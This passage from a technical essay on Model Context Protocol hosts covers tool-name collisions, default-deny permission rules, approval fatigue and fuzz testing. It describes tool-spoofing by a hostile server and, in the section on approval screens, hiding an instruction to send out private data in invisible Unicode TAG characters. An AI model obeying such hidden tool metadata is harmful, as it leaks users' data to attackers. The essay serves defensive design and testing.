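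Tyk, which makes software for managing web interfaces, has a gateway that can turn an existing web service's operations into MCP tools. If an operation has no identifier, Tyk generates a name and adds a hash or a number when that name is already in use. If an identifier supplied by the developer clashes, Tyk refuses to save the configuration until someone changes one of the names. These rules are sensible within one company's catalogue, where a clash between two chosen names is probably a copying mistake. Between servers that don't trust each other, an automatic suffix is safe only if permissions don't depend on the resulting name.

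### Default-deny as an exact rule

Default-deny means that the host refuses whatever it can't positively match to a permission. Let *T*(*k*) be the set of connected tools with the key *k*. Let *M*(*t*) be the set of labels in saved bindings that match tool *t*'s server identity, original name and digest. A call to *k* that needs permission *p* runs only if

*T*(*k*) = {*t*}, *M*(*t*) = {*l*} and *p* ∈ *P*(*l*).

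In words, exactly one tool must have the key, exactly one label must match that tool, and the label must carry the permission. The host never settles for the closest match. Applied to the worker's approval of ledger's tool, the rule gives these results:

| Situation | Tools with the key | Matching labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | ledger's | read invoices | Ledger's tool runs |
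| Quickcharts adds an exact copy, which gets its own key | quickcharts' | none | The host refuses the copy, and ledger's tool still runs |
| Quickcharts adds Read-Invoice, and the host's keys ignore the server | both | not needed | The host refuses both |
| Ledger adds a field for bank details | ledger's | none | The host refuses until the worker approves the new definition |
| The company saves a second binding for ledger's tool, labelled "pay invoices" | ledger's | two | The host refuses until the company removes one |

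In the third row, quickcharts can't read the invoice number but can stop the worker from looking up invoices. Putting the server in the key prevents this, because the refusal then affects only the new tool. A host that can't change its keys could instead discard every tool without a matching binding before it counts the tools in *T*(*k*). Ledger's tool would then be the only one left, whatever the load order.

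Under default-deny, the host can still ask the user for approval. It can refuse the call first, then show the user the server's verified identity and what has changed. If the user approves, the host saves a new binding and the next call passes the rule.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends in *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* that companies keep a registry of approved tools and block everything else by default. Each entry records the approved version and the security review's expiry date, and automatic checks compare the registry with the tools in use. AWS warns that its own gateway doesn't block tools by default, so any agent that can reach the gateway can use a newly added tool immediately unless the company also sets a policy that forbids it.

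### How often honest tools would fail the rule

Chen and colleagues built a system that recognises tools by their responses. In one test, it had to find the trusted tool among eight impostors with the same description. When it had to choose every time, 4.4% of its choices were wrong. With a strict threshold, it made no wrong choices but reached a decision in only 15% of cases.

Honest servers can share tool names, too. In Microsoft's survey of 1,470 servers, ten offered a tool called list_tables, while update_task, generate_image and send_message each appeared on nine. Among ten servers picked at random, the chance that two would share one of the survey's ten most common tool names is about 3%. The risk is higher for people who connect similar services.

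Normalisation adds to these clashes. The survey also found tools called search-web, search_web, web_search and websearch. A host that turns hyphens into underscores merges the first two, and one that removes separators also merges the last two with each other. These clashes don't matter if the key includes the server, so a well-designed host should rarely have to refuse a legitimate tool because of its name.

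Changed definitions are a bigger cost. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, examined 604 releases of 39 MCP server packages published over 21 months. They counted how many times a user would have had to approve an existing tool again under different rules:

| The host asks again when | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
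| The new schema might allow something that the old one did not | 645 |

Most of the 2,004 approvals were for popular third-party servers, which needed about eight per update. The official reference servers needed about one for every three updates. Each approval is counted per tool, so a host could ask far less often by showing all the changes in an update on one screen.

The researchers proposed the third rule themselves. It would require approval for a new version of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, because the new schema let the caller choose the command interpreter. It would not require approval for a release that only restricted the permitted arguments. Like FastMCP's recipe, however, the rule misses hostile instructions added to a description. Checking descriptions as well would again require at least 807 approvals for releases that changed only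 a tool's description or title.

Existing software mostly avoids these prompts by not checking. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP products and could determine how six of them handle a tool whose schema widens. None of the six asked the user to approve the tool again. In Visual Studio Code, the approval remains in effect because the tool's identifier comes from its name.

Updates are unevenly spread, so some users would see far more prompts than others. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the official MCP registry for 89 days. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, but three-quarters of the entries with enough observations never changed. The study tracked short registry entries rather than tool definitions, which may change more often.

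Inconsistent hashing would add false alarms. When Bharti compared saved hashes with newly calculated ones, 34 of 781 entries appeared to have changed only because one program had removed leading and trailing spaces and the other had not.

Honest providers also move to new addresses. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), 4.2% of MCP servers with several versions in the registry had changed their host address while keeping the same identifier. A host that identifies servers by address would refuse these servers until the user approved them again.

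### People who stop reading

Asking the user helps only if they read the question. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described giving up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and prompts that didn't explain a command's effect contributed to 31.

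Something similar happens when people review code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and late decisions on code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into their comments. This suggests that people check less carefully as a task becomes familiar, though it isn't direct evidence about tool prompts.

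*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting helps when a mistake is visible and reversible, but it can't take back an invoice number that quickcharts has already received.

Better prompts can reduce the number of questions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers limited permissions, such as searching one folder, and can apply them to later calls. On recorded sessions, it allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had permitted. Fifteen of the 16 people who tried it preferred it to ordinary prompts. However, the paper assumes that servers aren't malicious, so its results are little evidence that the system could tell ledger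 from quickcharts.

The host should therefore ask the worker only about decisions the worker can make. The worker may know whether the company has moved its accounts server, but can't choose between two identical definitions, which is also why Claude Sonnet 5's clarifying questions were of limited use. An administrator or developer should fix ambiguous labels and duplicate keys.

### When the approval screen leaves text out

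An attentive user can still approve something that the screen doesn't show. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, a study from July 2026, demonstrated this with Unicode's little-used TAG block. The block contains a counterpart for each ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark, but these characters are invisible in common fonts.

An attacker can hide a sentence by adding the hexadecimal number E0000 to the code of each character. The letter "e" (U+0065), for example, becomes U+E0065. In the study's example, the approval screen shows the tool description "Formats code neatly," but the model receives that sentence followed by a hidden instruction to send out private data.

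The study tested eight ways of planting hostile content in what a server sends. All eight delivered the content to the point where a host would pass it to the model, but only the TAG characters disappeared from the approval view. Another technique gave hostile tools the trusted names read_file and list_dir, which were visible but would have given a user no reason to object.

These results come from a simulated approval screen that removes invisible characters, so they don't show which real products have the problem. The study also didn't test whether models obey the hidden text. Shaikh and Montaruli found no successful attack in 209 runs of a scenario based on Unicode encoding, which suggests that many models ignore such instructions.

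Hidden characters in a tool's name can cause trouble even if the model ignores them. Suppose quickcharts offers a tool called read_invoice with an invisible character at the end, which appears on the screen as read_invoice. If the host removes invisible characters when it builds a key, the policy may also treat the tool as read_invoice, while the router still uses the longer original name. The screen, the policy and the router then don't all match the name to the same tool.

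A host can prevent this by accepting only the English letters, digits and few punctuation marks that MCP recommends for tool names. This also excludes letters from other alphabets that look English, such as the Cyrillic "о". But it blocks legitimate tools with Chinese names, for example, so a host that needs them should convert each character to a distinct code instead. A lowercase "l" and a capital "I" still look the same in many fonts, so the prompt should always identify the server.

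Descriptions need a different fix because they can legitimately be in any language. The study recommends that the approval screen show everything the model will receive, with a visible mark for any character the font can't display.

### Four rules for a fuzz test

A host may follow default-deny on paper and still contain a mistake in its code. Fuzz testing is a way to look for such mistakes by running software on large numbers of generated inputs and checking whether any of them breaks a stated rule. For tool names, the inputs are sets of servers and tools, and there are four rules:

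1. No two servers' tools share a key. If *s*₁ ≠ *s*₂, then *N*(*s*₁, *n*₁) ≠ *N*(*s*₂, *n*₂). WeKnora broke this rule.
2. Adding an untrusted server never reroutes an existing call or widens a permission. An existing call may reach the same tool as before or fail with an error, but it must not reach another tool.
3. Load order doesn't matter. Cursor broke this rule by running whichever tool came first in its configuration, as Li and Gao found.
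4. The approval screen, the policy and the router agree on the tool. Cursor also broke this one when its chat named one server and the command ran on another.

Kumar recommends a similar test for agents. The tester registers two under identical or equivalent names, in any order, and the software must reject the names or keep sending each request to the intended agent.

The following pseudocode checks all four rules:

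```
repeat 100,000 times:
    trusted = random_server()
    hostile = imitate(trusted)    # copy it, then change a few characters
    approve(trusted)
    before = load([trusted])

    for order in [trusted, hostile], [hostile, trusted]:
        host = load(order)

        # Rule 1
        check that key(tool) is different for every tool on both servers

        # Rule 2
        for k in before.keys:
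            check that host.route(k) is before.route(k) or an error
        check that no tool on hostile has a permission

        # Rule 4
        for k in host.keys:
            check that host.screen(k), host.policy(k) and host.route(k)
                  give the same server, tool and digest

        save host

    # Rule 3
    check that the two saved hosts behave the same
```

The test has to calculate each tool's key separately. The host's finished table would never contain a duplicate, because one tool would already have overwritten the other. The router should also make real calls to harmless test servers that record what they receive, because a test of the names alone would have missed Cursor's fault.

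### Generating names that might collide

Completely random names are nearly useless for this test. Two random names of eight small letters match about once in 209 billion tries. Two random names of three characters, drawn from a set of only four characters, match once in 64. The generator should therefore use short names from a small set and make the changes that an attacker would try:

- For separators, it moves an underscore, dot or hyphen between the server's name and the tool's name, adds a second one, or replaces one with another.
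- For letter case, it changes some letters to capitals.
- For Unicode, it adds invisible characters, swaps in look-alike letters, and writes accented letters in both of their standard forms, either as one character or as a letter followed by an accent.
- For length limits, it creates names just below, at and above 64 and 128 characters, with differences at the start, in the middle or at the end.

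It should also copy some tools exactly, and sometimes remove or reload a server between calls.

### One failing input

Suppose a host reserves the double underscore as described earlier, so it refuses any server nickname that contains a double underscore or ends in an underscore. It also replaces dots with underscores, but its developers mistakenly have it check the nickname before replacing the dots.

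The company has registered its accounts server as "acme_inc.", with a dot at the end because someone copied the name from "Acme Inc." The generator imitates this server by removing the dot and adding an underscore to the start of the tool's name:

| Step | Trusted server | Hostile server |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname | acme_inc. | acme_inc |
| Tool name | read_invoice | _read_invoice |
| Does the nickname pass the check? | yes | yes |
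| Nickname after conversion | acme_inc_ | acme_inc |
| Key | acme_inc___read_invoice | acme_inc___read_invoice |

Both keys contain three underscores in a row, which breaks the first rule. If the last tool to load overwrites the earlier one and the hostile server loads second, the hostile server receives the invoice number and the worker's approval. That breaks the second rule. Reversing the load order sends the call to the trusted server instead, which breaks the third.

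The developers can fix this by replacing the dots before checking the nickname. The host would then refuse "acme_inc_" because it ends in an underscore. The next run would probably reveal another fault, because the nicknames "acme.inc" and "acme_inc" are the same after conversion. The host therefore also has to compare converted nicknames with one another.

### Why hand-picked tests miss cases

Handwritten tests usually check for mistakes the developer has already thought of. Wassette's tests used valid component names, for example, and OpenClaw's regression tests cover faults its developers knew about. Such tests are therefore weaker evidence than fuzz tests that no other faults exist. But they are quick to run and easy to understand, so developers should save each failing input from the fuzz test as a permanent test.

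A fixed set of tests can miss many failures. MCP's official Python and TypeScript software passed all 42 applicable checks in the official test suite, but *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the code with the specification and confirmed 13 failures to enforce it in the Python version and 19 in the TypeScript version. These failures concerned message contents and session rules, not the mapping of names to servers.

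Generated inputs also exposed mistakes in SchemaCaps. Ameur and colleagues generated 600 pairs of old and new schemas, of which 330 gave the caller more authority. The version of their rule submitted for review accepted 27 of those 330 without asking the user. The faults came from two situations the researchers had overlooked, including the removal of a required field. Their earlier automatic check had also missed one of the two. A fuzz test can likewise miss a fault if developers build the same mistaken assumption into both the host and the check.

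### What a clean result leaves open

If 100,000 generated inputs produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 100,000 inputs from the same generator would fail. This bound is of little use against an attacker, who can look for a name that the generator never produces.

A developer can test every combination of very short names. Five characters, such as a, b, an underscore, a hyphen and a dot, make 155 names of up to three characters. Pairing every server name with every tool name gives 24,025 combinations, which a computer can check for duplicate keys almost instantly. This would find both faults in the example above, but not faults that depend on length limits or unusual characters.

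Model checking applies the same idea to sequences of actions. A program explores every state of a simplified model, up to a fixed limit. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026), a model of MCP combined with a second use of MCP broke five of seven security rules. *AgentRFC* (2026) describes how to turn such failures into tests that run on real software. Developers could model loading, approval and routing this way, though a simplified model may leave out the code that contains the mistake.

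Testing the mapping also can't show what a tool does after it receives a call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a call to the database server DBHub that changed the database in version 0.22.2, even in read-only mode, but was refused by version 0.22.6. A host could send that call to the right server every time and still damage the data.

### Published fuzzing of agent tools

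*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) fuzzed 3,405 tools on 273 MCP servers. The software reads a tool's description to work out what each argument means, then generates harmful values, such as a file path that leads outside the permitted folder. The researchers confirmed security bugs in 343 tools, about one in ten.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) describes tests of MCP servers on the public internet. The testing software sends malformed messages and looks for replies that reveal internal details. It also requests the list of tools twice, up to 30 seconds apart, and reports any server that changes a tool's name or schema without announcing it.

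Neither project tests how a host connects names to servers and permissions. Ananto and colleagues assume that the host sends each call to the right tool, an assumption that failed in Cursor. No published study appears to have fuzzed that part of a host, so there are no figures for how many hosts would break the four rules.
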